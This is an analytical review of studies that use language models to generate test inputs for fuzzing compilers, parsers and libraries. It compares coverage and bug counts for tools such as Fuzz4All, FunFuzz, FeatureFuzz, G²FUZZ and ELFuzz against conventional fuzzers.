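If a model could write unusual programs on request, researchers wouldn't need to collect old bugs. Deng and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on the same 50 functions, giving it no historical code. They first asked for typical examples of each function's use, then for various kinds of unusual program. The table counts only functions called by valid programs.

| Request | Functions called | Share valid | Lines covered |
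|---|---|---|---|
| A typical example | 102 | 55% | 20,454 |
| A use not seen in the training data | 190 | 48% | 21,077 |
| A very creative use | 201 | 44% | 20,971 |
| An unconventional use | 212 | 42% | 20,759 |
| A use that is rare in practice | 200 | 42% | 20,759 |
| A very strange use | 181 | 36% | 20,377 |

The requests evidently changed the programs ChatGPT wrote, which failed more often and called up to twice as many functions. But coverage rose by 3% at most, and the request for very strange programs slightly reduced it, so most of the additional functions must have added few new lines. Two of the requests have exactly the same coverage, which may be a copying error, but the differences are small either way.

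Deng and colleagues present the experiment as a sign that models can follow instructions to write more interesting programs. The number of functions supports this, but the line coverage gives little reason to ask for strange programs instead of using old bugs. FuzzGPT, given the opening lines of old programs, covered nearly 5,000 more lines on these functions than ChatGPT did with its best prompt. The two results came from different models, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the old code.

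One reason for the small effect may be that words such as "strange" do not specify which part of the program should be unusual. An old bug can supply a specific oddity, such as a tensor with a dimension of length zero.

### Removing ChatFuzz's sample file

Hu and colleagues tested zero-shot inputs for programs that read structured text or source code. They had each of ChatFuzz's two models write files for eight hours, without AFL++'s mutations. The standard prompt contained the name of the format and a sample file, which the zero-shot prompt left out. The table gives the number of edges covered, along with the results of AFL++'s own eight-hour runs.

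| Program | Chat model, with sample | Completion model, with sample | No sample (same figures for both models) | AFL++ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jq (JSON) | 3,837 | 4,043 | 3,555 | 4,045 |
| php (PHP) | 18,995 | 20,021 | 18,364 | 22,083 |
| mujs (JavaScript) | 11,233 | 13,763 | 6,819 | 9,149 |
| xml (XML) | 7,217 | 7,832 | 6,209 | 7,687 |

Removing the sample reduced average coverage by 16% with the chat model and by 23% with the completion model. At least one of these averages is suspect, because the paper prints the same results for both models when the sample is removed. If those results came from only one of the models, only that model's average can be right, and the other model's loss is unknown.

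The averages also depend heavily on mujs, where coverage fell by 39% or 50%. Without mujs, the mean losses are 8% and 14%. On php, the loss was only 3% with the chat model.

In the standard version of ChatFuzz, the sample file shows the model the format and also gives it feedback from the search. ChatFuzz keeps files that reach new edges and uses them as later samples, so the prompt changes as the search progresses. The zero-shot prompt stays the same for eight hours, and the files differ only because of the model's random sampling. Hu and colleagues removed the example and the feedback together, so we can't tell from their test which mattered more.

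The zero-shot files also covered between 12% and 25% fewer edges than AFL++ did alone. When given samples, the completion model covered more edges than AFL++ on mujs and xml and nearly as many on jq. This comparison is rough, since AFL++ starts from existing seeds and can run far more inputs in the same time. It also doesn't show whether the zero-shot files reached any edges that AFL++ missed.

Zero-shot inputs cover more code than DeepREL but apparently not more than AFL++, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on the tool used for comparison. DeepREL stops reaching new code within seconds, whereas AFL++ can build on its own discoveries for hours. A newer model does not necessarily change this. ChipFuzzer used much more recent models, but without guidance it still covered less than conventional processor fuzzers.

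### Starting a greybox fuzzer from model-written files

Model-written files could still be useful as seeds, because a greybox fuzzer can improve on them. Their value then depends on the tester's existing corpus, or collection of seeds. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 give a better idea of what model-written files add to a good corpus.

In *SeedAIchemy*, Wen, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) compared four starting corpora on Magma, a benchmark that puts real, known bugs back into current versions of widely used software. They ran AFL++ for 24 hours from each corpus and repeated every run ten times. The table shows coverage relative to Magma's own hand-selected corpus.

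| Starting corpus | Relative coverage | Bugs triggered |
|---|---|---|
| One file | 0.68 | 19.9 |
| Files from model-written scripts (G²FUZZ) | 0.76 | 25.1 |
| Files found with model-written searches (SeedAIchemy) | 0.91 | 33.9 |
| Magma's corpus | 1.00 | 35.3 |

G²FUZZ comes closest to zero-shot generation, although its model writes Python scripts that produce the files rather than the files themselves. After a full day of mutation, starting from its corpus led to 12% more coverage than starting from a single file, but 24% less than starting from the hand-selected corpus.

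SeedAIchemy uses a model to write queries that find existing files on the web, on GitHub and in bug trackers, not to create inputs. The model costs about six cents per corpus. The files it found triggered significantly more bugs than G²FUZZ's, and about as many as the hand-selected ones. But on OpenSSL, neither automatic corpus covered as much code as the single file.

Wen and colleagues conclude that having a model search for seeds is better than having it write them. Their results support this for the one generator they tested, on a benchmark that includes images, audio and PDF files as well as text. SeedAIchemy may also have had an advantage, because bug trackers may contain the files that first exposed Magma's bugs. Wen and colleagues removed any file that crashed the target immediately, but acknowledge that this may not remove the whole advantage.

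Each run used only one of the four corpora, so the study doesn't show what model-written files would add to a good collection. Vaidya, Böhme and D'Antoni (2025), in *Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models*, tested this on six compiler projects. All six are built on MLIR, a framework for making compilers, and define small specialised languages called dialects. Models have little public code in these dialects to learn from.

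Their tool, Germinator, uses an open model with 7 billion parameters to write 1,000 seeds and restricts its output to the dialect's grammar. If a project has existing tests, the prompt includes four of them, so the seeds in this experiment are not zero-shot. Vaidya and colleagues gave two fuzzers, Grammarinator and SynthFuzz, either the existing tests alone or the tests plus the new seeds. They ran each combination five times for 24 hours. The table shows average coverage, in thousands of lines, for the five projects whose approximate test counts appear in the paper's main text.

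| Project | Existing tests | Grammarinator, without and with seeds | SynthFuzz, without and with seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | 80 | 4.5 → 6.8 (+51%) | 4.7 → 7.2 (+53%) |
| HEIR | 170 | 10.1 → 12.5 (+24%) | 11.7 → 13.3 (+14%) |
| CIRCT | 650 | 38.8 → 44.7 (+15%) | 48.5 → 53.9 (+11%) |
| IREE | 1,100 | 56.0 → 59.5 (+6%) | 65.0 → 67.2 (+3%) |
| MLIR | 2,000 | 48.1 → 49.1 (+2%) | 58.1 → 59.4 (+2%) |

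The percentages are calculated from the coverage figures and differ from those in the paper's text. They fall steadily from about 50% to 2% as the number of existing tests rises. On the sixth project, Torch-MLIR, the seeds added 1% with Grammarinator and 21% with SynthFuzz.

This is the most useful evidence for someone who already has a fuzzer and a test suite. It measures what the seeds add after a full day, so it excludes code that the fuzzer would have reached anyway. Using 1,000 random programs from the same grammars made little difference or reduced coverage, so having more seeds does not explain the gains.

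But the trend has other possible explanations. The projects also differ in size and maturity, and 1,000 new seeds are a much larger addition to 80 tests than to 2,000. The pattern is also less regular in absolute terms. With Grammarinator, the seeds added 2,300 lines to Triton's coverage, 5,900 to CIRCT's and 1,000 to MLIR's.

The gains are also weak evidence of what the model could do without help. When Vaidya and colleagues removed the grammar constraint, only 4% to 5% of the model's programs were syntactically valid, and producing 1,000 usable seeds took about an hour and a half or more, instead of six minutes.

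### Popular languages and longer runs

C is a much easier language for a model because so much C code is public. *FunFuzz* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) tested the C compilers GCC and Clang. GPT-4.1 condenses documentation into prompts, and a smaller open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, writes the programs. Five parallel searches favour programs that reach new lines of the compiler's code and include those programs in later prompts. The inputs are not zero-shot, because they rely on documentation and feedback, but FunFuzz doesn't need an existing corpus.

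The study compared FunFuzz with Fuzz4All, an earlier language-model fuzzer that also starts from documentation, and Kitten, a conventional fuzzer that mutates a curated corpus of compiler tests. The table shows averages from three 24-hour runs.

| Fuzzer | Programs compiled | GCC lines | Clang lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzz4All | 238,222 | 292,872 | 597,822 |
| Kitten, with curated corpus | 857,567 | 316,900 | 620,312 |
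| FunFuzz, without corpus | 252,283 | 329,905 | 634,091 |
| FunFuzz, with Kitten's corpus | 479,888 | 372,275 | 653,402 |

Without a corpus, FunFuzz covered 4% more of GCC and 2% more of Clang than Kitten did with one. Adding Kitten's corpus increased FunFuzz's coverage by another 13% on GCC and 3% on Clang. A day of model-written programs had evidently missed some code that existing tests could lead to. Part of this gain came from compiling nearly twice as many programs when FunFuzz started from the corpus. When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues compared the two versions after 238,222 programs each, the corpus added 7% on GCC and 1% on Clang.

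The model also seems to add coverage beyond what a good corpus provides. Starting from the same corpus, FunFuzz covered 17% more of GCC and 5% more of Clang than Kitten. The two fuzzers differ in many ways besides the model, so we can't attribute the whole gap to it. Comparing FunFuzz with a version that used ordinary mutations instead of the model would have better isolated the model's contribution.

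FunFuzz's coverage was still rising at the end of the 24 hours, while Kitten's had begun to level off earlier. A longer run might have widened the gap. By contrast, the lead of the ChatFuzz for processors over TheHuzz shrank as the number of tests grew. FunFuzz keeps updating its prompts during the run, which may reduce repetition.

Repetition was a serious problem for Fuzz4All. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues ran five separate copies of it, which together covered 12% fewer lines of GCC than a single copy, even though they compiled slightly more programs. The researchers attribute the lower coverage to programs that exercised the same parts of GCC. For C++, five copies covered 15% more of GCC than one, but they also compiled more than twice as many programs.

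Two shorter tests help separate the effects of feedback and instructions. In three-hour runs on the C compilers, choosing earlier programs by their coverage instead of at random increased total coverage by 10% on GCC and 4% on Clang. For the C++ compilers, the gains were 2% and 1%.

Giving each of the five searches its own topic, such as memory allocation or error handling, had a similar effect. Compared with giving them all the same topic, it increased GCC's coverage by 11% for C and 8% for C++, but Clang's by only about 1%. At least on GCC, naming specific topics helped more than asking ChatGPT for strange programs did on PyTorch. The two experiments differ too much for a firm conclusion, but a list of topics is an easy way to vary a prompt when there are no examples.

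*SDLLMFuzz* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzer in which a model writes seeds from documentation and existing files, then revises its approach using information from crashes. The paper reports that it found more bugs than AFL++ on Magma after both 24 and 48 hours, and that removing the model's seeds caused the largest drop in performance. Doubling the time increased the number of bugs by only about 5% to 10% for every method.

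But this is weak evidence about coverage. Zou and colleagues list edge coverage among their measures but give no results for it, and they do not name the language model they used. Stray chatbot markup in the text also raises doubts about how carefully they checked the paper.

The main gap in these comparisons is marginal coverage. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues show which GCC failures the fuzzers found in common, but their main coverage results are totals. Deng and colleagues compare FuzzGPT's and TitanFuzz's crashes one by one, but not the lines the two fuzzers covered. Since the coverage tools already record which lines or edges each run reaches, reporting the overlap would require little extra work.

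The seed experiments also used fairly weak models by the standards of late 2026. Germinator's model and the one that writes FunFuzz's programs are small enough to run on a single graphics processor. A stronger model might write better zero-shot seeds, especially for rare formats, but it would take longer or cost more per file. To show an improvement, it would have to add coverage to a good existing corpus within the same time and budget.

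## Do model-written inputs cover more than grammar-based and hand-written generators?

Compilers offer the best evidence on this question, because they have mature hand-written generators and because several groups have rerun the same language-model fuzzer, Fuzz4All, on them. FunFuzz was compared against it in tests on GCC and Clang. *Fuzz4All* (2023) presents it as a tool for any language that a model can write. In the published version, Xia, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024) argue for looking beyond older generators because Csmith supports only a limited set of C++ features, none newer than 2011, and six months of fuzzing with it found no new bugs in the latest releases of GCC and Clang.

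### Fuzz4All and its baselines

Fuzz4All uses two models. GPT-4 condenses documentation into four candidate descriptions of the language or feature to test. StarCoder, a smaller open model, writes 30 programs from each description, and Fuzz4All keeps the description that produced the most valid programs. StarCoder then writes programs in batches. After the first batch, the prompt also includes a valid program from the previous batch and an instruction to write a new program, change the included one or write an equivalent. Fuzz4All does not measure coverage while it runs.

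The main experiment ran each fuzzer for 24 hours and repeated every run five times. It measured line coverage on one target for each of six languages: the C and C++ compilers in GCC, the Java compiler, the tools for the Go language, CVC5 (a solver for logical formulas) and Qiskit (a Python library for quantum computing). A program counts as valid if the target accepts it, which for a compiler means the program compiles.

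| Target | Baseline | Lines, baseline | Lines, Fuzz4All | Programs (share valid), baseline | Programs (share valid), Fuzz4All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC (C) | Csmith | 111,668 | 198,927 | 61,883 (99.99%) | 44,324 (37.26%) |
| GCC (C) | GrayC | 167,453 | 198,927 | 104,326 (95.96%) | 44,324 (37.26%) |
| GCC (C++) | YARPGen | 166,614 | 210,743 | 255,581 (99.99%) | 26,365 (40.74%) |
| CVC5 | TypeFuzz | 46,174 | 57,674 | 43,001 (93.24%) | 36,054 (47.63%) |
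| Go | go-fuzz | 38,024 | 43,317 | 20,002 (100%) | 22,817 (23.02%) |
| Java | Hephaestus | 10,285 | 16,552 | 728,217 (57.22%) | 31,967 (49.05%) |
| Qiskit | MorphQ | 19,929 | 34,988 | 38,474 (100%) | 33,454 (24.90%) |

Fuzz4All covered the most lines on all six targets, by 14% to 76%. On C, it covered 78% more than Csmith but only 19% more than GrayC, which mutates existing programs instead of building them from rules. On C++, YARPGen produced about 24 times as many valid programs as Fuzz4All but covered 21% fewer lines.

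A hand-written generator can use only the features its developers wrote rules for, however many programs it makes. The baseline for Go relies on a separate template for each library and has none for `runtime`, where Fuzz4All caused a crash by passing an empty pointer to a function. In Qiskit, one of Fuzz4All's programs gave a register the same name as a built-in operation, and the library then wrote a file it could not read back. MorphQ could not have found this bug because its templates never name registers.

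Line coverage probably makes the model look better than it is, though. Csmith and YARPGen leave out parts of the language so that each program they generate has a single correct result. Hephaestus is designed to generate some programs with type errors. Most of Fuzz4All's programs were invalid, so some of the extra lines it covered may be in code that reports errors.

Fuzz4All found 98 bugs across nine targets, and developers confirmed 64 of them as new. The paper has no matching bug counts for the baselines. Fuzz4All checked mainly for crashes, so it would normally have missed bugs that made a compiler produce a wrong program without crashing.

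### Fuzz4All without examples

One of the shorter experiments comes close to testing strictly zero-shot inputs. With the example programs removed from the prompt, StarCoder worked from the same short description every time. The only feedback was the initial choice among four descriptions. The figures in the last two columns are averages from four runs. Each run produced 10,000 programs, less than half of what Fuzz4All usually wrote in a day.

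| Target | Best baseline, 24 hours | Description only | Full Fuzz4All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC (C) | 167,453 | 143,349 | 185,491 |
| GCC (C++) | 166,614 | 190,288 | 193,845 |
| CVC5 | 46,174 | 50,089 | 53,069 |
| Go | 38,024 | 35,839 | 37,981 |
| Java | 10,285 | 15,444 | 16,209 |
| Qiskit | 19,929 | 32,663 | 33,913 |

On four of the six targets, these nearly zero-shot programs covered more than the best baseline did in a full day. On C, they covered 28% more than Csmith but 14% less than GrayC, and on Go they covered 6% less than the best baseline. This is better evidence for zero-shot inputs than the ChatFuzz test without sample files, although the baselines here are mostly generators rather than greybox fuzzers like AFL++.

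Adding an example to the prompt, without the other two instructions, raised coverage by 27% on C and by less than 3% on the other targets. Omitting the description also had the largest effect on C, where coverage fell by 30%, compared with 1% to 9% on the other targets. According to the paper's text, having no description always led to the lowest coverage, but in its table, uncondensed documentation gave slightly lower coverage than no documentation on CVC5.

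### What happened when other groups ran Fuzz4All

*FeatureFuzz* (2026), which introduces another compiler fuzzer, reports the most informative rerun. It tested seven fuzzers on GCC 13 and LLVM 18, the compiler framework that includes Clang. Each fuzzer ran five times for 24 hours on each compiler. Fuzz4All used Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model than StarCoder.

| Fuzzer | Source of its programs | Valid | GCC lines | LLVM lines | Crashes |
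|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureFuzz | Model, given features of old bugs | 39.76% | 420,239 | 232,304 | 167 |
| MetaMut | Mutated compiler tests | 84.52% | 331,381 | 224,654 | 60 |
| SFT | Model fine-tuned on old bugs | 72.89% | 325,110 | 217,780 | 48 |
| Mut4All | Mutated compiler tests | 47.92% | 286,987 | 206,242 | 11 |
| Fuzz4All | Model, given documentation | 35.67% | 183,780 | 169,059 | 12 |
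| YARPGen | Hand-written rules | 79.03% | 146,800 | 109,423 | 0 |
| LegoFuzz | Stitched-together functions | 99.39% | 134,825 | 106,570 | 0 |

Fuzz4All again covered more code than YARPGen, by 25% on GCC and 54% on LLVM. The GCC figure is almost the same as in the original paper, even though a different group ran the test with a different model. The advantage over generators that build programs from hand-written rules therefore looks real.

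Mutating a good set of existing programs worked much better than either. MetaMut covered 80% more of GCC than Fuzz4All and 33% more of LLVM. It starts from GCC's official test suite and applies mutation rules that a language model wrote before fuzzing began. The result therefore counts against having a model write every input, but not against using models at all.

FeatureFuzz also improved coverage with model-written programs, reaching 27% more of GCC's code and 3% more of LLVM's than MetaMut did. Before fuzzing, a model turned the reports and fixes for 18,158 old GCC bugs into short descriptions of unusual language features. During fuzzing, a second model added related features to a random selection of these, and a third wrote one program that combined them all.

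The old bugs seem to matter more than the rest of FeatureFuzz's design. With features chosen at random and both the second model and coverage feedback switched off, FeatureFuzz still covered 400,886 lines of GCC. Its advantage over MetaMut did not come simply from better material, because MetaMut's starting programs included all the code from the same bugs. After fine-tuning on that code, Qwen3-32B (SFT in the table) covered 77% more of GCC than Fuzz4All did with the unmodified model. FuzzGPT's results on PyTorch also suggest that old bugs are useful.

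Although Fuzz4All did poorly overall, it found crashes that better fuzzers missed. MetaMut found none of Fuzz4All's 12 crashes, and 4 of the 12 appeared in no other fuzzer's runs. *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators* (2025) reports a similar result for IssueMut, a tool that applies 587 mutation rules drawn from old bug reports. IssueMut averaged 64 crashes, while Fuzz4All found only 9 distinct ones in seven 24-hour runs on each compiler, but IssueMut missed 5 of those 9. According to the paper, a fair comparison is impractical because Fuzz4All needs a graphics processor and IssueMut does not. For someone who already runs a mutation-based fuzzer, a few extra crashes may still be worth a day of computing.

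Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also compared FunFuzz with other tools by the bugs each found. Over three 24-hour runs on GCC's C compiler, Fuzz4All found 5 distinct failures, the conventional mutator Kitten found 9 and FunFuzz found 14. On Clang, Kitten found slightly more than FunFuzz, 26 to 24, and Fuzz4All found 14. When FunFuzz started from Kitten's collection of compiler tests, it did far better than either tool alone, finding 34 failures in GCC and 52 in Clang.

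### Compilers that produce wrong code

The strongest case for hand-written generators is miscompilation, where the compiler finishes normally but produces a program that behaves wrongly. Testing for these bugs requires programs with only one correct result, which language models don't guarantee.

Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, found no miscompilations among the bugs that Fuzz4All and another language-model fuzzer, WhiteFox, had reported in GCC and LLVM. Their own tool, LegoFuzz, found 30 miscompilations and 36 crashes. In LegoFuzz, a model rewrites functions from real projects so that they take and return only integers and avoid undefined behaviour. A conventional program then joins these functions under strict rules, checking the values it needs to keep the result predictable. Model-written code can therefore expose miscompilations if something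 other than the model controls what the combined code does.

Ni and Li also compared coverage after 10,000 programs from each tool, and LegoFuzz covered over 50,000 more lines of GCC than Fuzz4All. In the FeatureFuzz experiment, Fuzz4All led LegoFuzz by about the same amount. LegoFuzz's totals are even harder to reconcile, because Ni and Li's percentages imply that it reached about 350,000 lines of GCC, while in the FeatureFuzz experiment it reached 134,825 after a full day.

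The two groups used different compiler versions and may have used different optimisation settings. LegoFuzz would benefit from heavy optimisation because its programs are meant to test it. Researchers also disagree about which files to count. *Mut4All* (2025) counts 1.12 million lines in GCC, but *GapForge* (2026) leaves out parts that generated C programs cannot reliably reach, such as support for non-x86 processors. Compiler coverage figures are therefore useful for comparing tools within one experiment, but not across papers.

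### XML, scripting languages and SQL

*How to Train Your Llama* (Mhiri, Börsig and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a language model with Nautilus, a grammar-based fuzzer, for generating XML. The team added files from Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, to AFL's queue while AFL tested two XML parsers for 24 hours. Nautilus also passed its files to AFL. AFL on its own started from the 156 XML files that the team used to train the model.

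The researchers adapted Llama 2 by ordinary fine-tuning and, separately, by prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers that steer it. The table shows the paths AFL reported. For prompt tuning, it shows the better of two settings.

| Source of inputs | libxml2 | TinyXML-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AFL alone | 1,698 | 411 |
| AFL and Nautilus | 4,826 | 1,396 |
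| AFL and unmodified Llama 2 | 10,705 | 894 |
| AFL and fine-tuned Llama 2 | 6,719 | 924 |
| AFL and prompt-tuned Llama 2 | 11,290 | 5,000 |

According to the paper's abstract, coverage was up to six times AFL's and up to 50% higher than the grammar-based fuzzer's. The gains in these path counts are much larger. On libxml2, the prompt-tuned model led to 6.6 times as many paths as AFL alone and 2.3 times as many as Nautilus. On TinyXML-2, it led to 12 times as many as AFL alone and 3.6 times as many as Nautilus. The abstract's figures may be based on another measure of coverage.

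The comparison is weaker than it looks. AFL's path count is roughly the number of inputs it has kept, and many of those can run nearly the same code. Mhiri and colleagues left the model's files in AFL's queue even when they added no coverage, which may have inflated the count. Nautilus used only its bundled sample XML grammar, and someone who knew the format could have written a better one. Even with that grammar, Nautilus beat the unmodified model on TinyXML-2 by more than half. None of the methods crashed either parser.

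Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMAFUZZ*, tested a model against grammar-based fuzzers on three scripting languages. Their tool adds a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to AFL++. For each target, they fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 pairs of files, each pair showing a file before and after a mutation that had led to new behaviour. They ran the tool ten times per target, for 24 hours each time, and compared it with plain AFL++ and three fuzzers designed for structured input (Nautilus, Gramatron and Grimoire).

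This comparison counted bugs rather than coverage. LLAMAFUZZ came first on PHP, with 13 bugs, and second on mruby, a small version of Ruby. Nautilus did well on mruby and on the JavaScript engine QuickJS but poorly on PHP. The paper fairly describes LLAMAFUZZ as competitive with grammar-based fuzzers. Its advantage was that it did reasonably well on all three targets, while each grammar-based tool did well on only some.

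Coverage figures are available only for the comparison with AFL++, and most of the programs in that comparison read binary formats. One exception is Kamailio, an internet call server that reads text messages. AFL++ covered 2,692 branches of Kamailio's message parser, compared with 3,491 with the unmodified model and 3,743 with the fine-tuned model. Giving AFL++ some of the fine-tuning files as extra seeds did not help, so the model's higher coverage was not just the result of repeating those files.

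Among these studies, only the QuickJS result directly compares a model with a grammar-based fuzzer on a JavaScript engine, and the grammar-based fuzzer did better. Hodován and Kiss did not test a language model on JerryScript, but their results show how well one would have to perform to compete. In five 48-hour runs, AFL++ with Grammarinator reached the most edges that other fuzzers missed and found the most distinct crashes. Its most productive mutation replaced part of a program with a fragment from an earlier input that had reached new code. This kind of grammar-based fuzzer starts from real test programs and uses feedback to guide it, while most of the baselines in the model papers lack one or the other.

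There is even less evidence for SQL. LLAMAFUZZ triggered a bug in the SQLite database that four other fuzzers missed, but all four were general-purpose tools without an SQL grammar, so the result does not show whether a model would beat a purpose-built SQL generator.

### Deep-learning libraries

TitanFuzz covered far more PyTorch and TensorFlow code than DeepREL, partly because it tested more functions, and it still led on line coverage in the later tests of FUEL. But it found fewer crashes than FlashFuzz, which uses a model only to connect each function to a conventional fuzzer that chooses the argument values. On these libraries, a model may be more useful for working out how to call a function than for choosing argument values. The evidence for FuzzGPT's lead over older tools still comes from Deng and colleagues' own measurements.

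### Speed, validity and variety

A grammar-based generator is fast and guarantees correct syntax, but someone has to write its rules. Csmith has grown to more than 80,000 lines of code, while the core of Fuzz4All, which uses a language model, has 872. LLAMAFUZZ also uses a model but takes more setup than Fuzz4All, because it needs about six hours of fine-tuning for each target, as well as thousands of examples from earlier fuzzing.

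Inputs per second is a poor measure of the difference in speed, because many inputs are invalid or nearly the same as earlier ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a grammar-based generator writes 200 inputs per second and a model writes one every two seconds.

| | Grammar-based generator | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per second | 200 | 0.5 |
| Share that are valid | 5% | 60% |
| Share of valid inputs that are distinct | 40% | 80% |
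| Valid, distinct inputs per second | 4 | 0.24 |

The generator's advantage falls from 400-fold to about 17-fold. If the target takes a full second to process each input, the generator's speed no longer helps. It delivers only 0.02 valid, distinct inputs per second, while the model delivers 0.24, or 12 times as many.

Compilers are slow targets, and Ni and Li found that compiling one test program often took several seconds. The model's speed disadvantage is also fairly small. In the original Fuzz4All experiment, Csmith produced only 1.4 times as many programs in a day as Fuzz4All. Ni and Li needed 12,121 seconds to generate 10,000 programs with Fuzz4All and 13,997 with Creal, a conventional tool that inserts real functions into Csmith's programs.

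The FeatureFuzz experiment shows that variety can make up for lower speed. The mutation-based fuzzers produced nearly 350,000 programs in 24 hours, and about 10,000 of them reached new lines of GCC. FeatureFuzz produced only about 50,000 programs, but 9,500 of them reached new lines. At the prices the team assumed, a day of FeatureFuzz programs would cost about seven dollars.

Model-written inputs are not always varied. FeatureFuzz reports that many of Fuzz4All's programs had a similar structure. In Fuzz4All's own tests, 8% of its programs were repeats when the prompt contained no example, compared with 4.7% for the full system.

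With a fast parser, by contrast, a greybox fuzzer can run hundreds or thousands of small files per second, while Mhiri and colleagues' fastest model took six seconds to write one XML file. Fine-tuning slowed it to 89 seconds per file, so it wrote only 980 in a day. A model cannot produce as many files as the fuzzer on such a target, so it has to write files that the fuzzer can build on.

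## Is it better to have the model write a generator than the inputs themselves?

A model that takes six seconds to write an XML file cannot keep up with a fast parser. It could instead write a small program that produces such files, which the tester can then run as often as needed. A toy version for a database might look like this:

```
for i in range(random.randint(1, 5)):
    print("INSERT INTO t VALUES (", random.randint(0, 99), ");")
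```

These two lines can produce more than ten billion different inputs, each adding between one and five rows to a table. But none of them will delete a row or store text, because the program has no code for that. A model writing the inputs directly could do either, but it would have to write every input itself.

### The cost argument

Generators have the clearest advantage for images, audio and other binary files, which general language models mostly cannot write directly. In *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 73% of the programs in FuzzBench, a widely used benchmark, accept only such files. Image models are too slow and expensive to produce these inputs at scale. A million images would take nearly 116 days at ten seconds each, and would cost $40,000 at the price Zhang and colleagues quote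 for OpenAI's DALL-E, $40 per 1,000 images.

For text, the saving is smaller. In the FeatureFuzz experiment, a model wrote some 50,000 compiler tests for about seven dollars. In Vikram and Padhye's *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026), a coding agent wrote a generator for $7.54 on average. Its generators for a small teaching compiler produced about 104 programs per second, at which rate 50,000 would take about eight minutes. The models and compilers differ, so the comparison is rough. The extra speed is useful only if the target can process the programs that fast, and GCC often can't.

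The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that counting model-written tests is misleading for these tools, since one generator can produce many inputs. Such a count also leaves out the conventional fuzzer that often does much of the testing afterwards.

### Three designs

Zhang and colleagues built G²FUZZ. *SeedAIchemy* reports that G²FUZZ's files were less useful as seeds than a hand-selected corpus. *ELFuzz* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) has a model improve generators over many rounds. Vikram and Padhye's Gentoo uses a coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files.

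| | G²FUZZ | ELFuzz | Gentoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The name of a file format | A program that writes random bytes | The target's source code |
| What the model writes | Python scripts for particular features of the format | Successive versions of a Python generator | A Java generator |
| Feedback | Error messages, and whether AFL++ finds new paths | Which code each version's inputs reach | Results of short fuzzing runs |
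| Use of the inputs | Seeds for AFL++ | Seeds for AFL++ | Finished tests, with or without coverage guidance |

### Python scripts for binary files

G²FUZZ works like this:

1. The model lists features that a file in the chosen format can have, such as a type of compression or several layers.
2. It writes a Python script for each feature. If a script fails, the model sees the error message and tries again.
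3. The model looks for rarer features that it left out of the first list and adds them to existing scripts.
4. AFL++ mutates the resulting files byte by byte.
5. If AFL++ stops finding new paths, the model changes a script again. It either adds a feature or structure, or imitates an earlier change that helped.

The list of features is meant to prevent repetition. When Zhang and colleagues asked for 100 JPEG generators that were as different as possible, without giving such a list, many of the images were repeats. The scripts can also leave the hardest work to existing libraries. For example, compressing the data in a TIFF image changes many sizes and positions that have to agree with each other, and an image library keeps them consistent.

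In 24-hour runs on ten programs, G²FUZZ with GPT-4 covered 59,642 edges in total, 35% more than the 44,205 covered by the best of four AFL++ configurations. But 79% of the additional edges came from ffmpeg, an audio and video tool. Without it, the gain was 15%. According to the paper's text, G²FUZZ had the highest coverage on nine of the ten programs, but in the paper's table an AFL++ configuration is ahead on two. On one of those two, pdftotext, AFL++ covered 11,257 edges and the better version of G²FUZZ covered 8,265.

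G²FUZZ found 143 distinct crashes, compared with 111 for the best AFL++ configuration. Across six programs from Magma, the counts add up to 32 bugs for G²FUZZ and 29 for the runner-up. In the latest versions of real software, G²FUZZ found ten bugs, while the best AFL++ configuration found five. Three of the ten received entries in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities.

G²FUZZ keeps costs low by calling the model only at the start and when the search stalls. A day of fuzzing one program cost at most 20 cents with GPT-3.5 and between $3.58 and $12.71 with GPT-4. With GPT-4, G²FUZZ covered only 6% more edges in total.

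Zhang and colleagues also traced new paths back to the files that led to them, attributing 82,001 to files from the first set of scripts and 141,340 to files from the modified scripts. Again, ffmpeg dominates the result. On the other nine programs, the first scripts led to about twice as many new paths as the modified ones, so one round of script-writing may provide most of the benefit for many targets.

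### Evolving a generator

ELFuzz makes much heavier use of its model, CodeLlama-13B, which runs on the tester's own machine. In each of 50 rounds, the model produces 200 new versions of the current generators by rewriting parts of one or combining two, and ELFuzz keeps ten. The model writes 10,000 programs in total before fuzzing begins.

To choose which versions to keep, ELFuzz runs 1,000 inputs from each and records the edges they reach. It compares which edges each version reaches, not only how many, so a version with low total coverage can still be valuable if it reaches code that the others miss. This comparison, which Chen and colleagues call the "fuzzer space", contributed more than any other part of the design. Removing it reduced coverage by up to 62.5%, while removing the operator that combines two generators reduced it by up to 26.2%.

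The team tested ELFuzz on seven programs, including SQLite, the standard Python interpreter and the logic solver cvc5. The baselines included grammars and rules that experts had written and others that older tools had inferred. ELFuzz's largest lead was on cvc5, where its inputs covered 434.8% more code than the next-best method's. This comparison used inputs generated in ten minutes, before AFL++ started mutating them.

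The size of the lead after a day of mutation depended on the format. AFL++ gradually reached similar coverage starting from the other methods' seeds for JSON and regular expressions, which have simple syntax. The lead shrank for XML and Python but remained large for SQLite, cvc5 and SVG images.

ELFuzz's seeds also triggered up to 174.0% more artificial bugs. In a separate 14-day test on cvc5, AFL++ used these seeds to find five previously unknown bugs, three of which the paper's abstract describes as exploitable.

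These comparisons leave out the time spent evolving the generators, which was about 20 to 56 hours for the six programs with published times. On SQLite, ELFuzz's seeds took 30 minutes to trigger three-quarters of the bugs they eventually found, while seeds from a hand-written grammar took 18 hours to trigger that many. But evolving the generator had already taken 40.6 hours, so with that time included, the grammar's seeds would have reached that number almost a day earlier. ELFuzz makes more sense if the tester has no grammar or plans to use the generator repeatedly.

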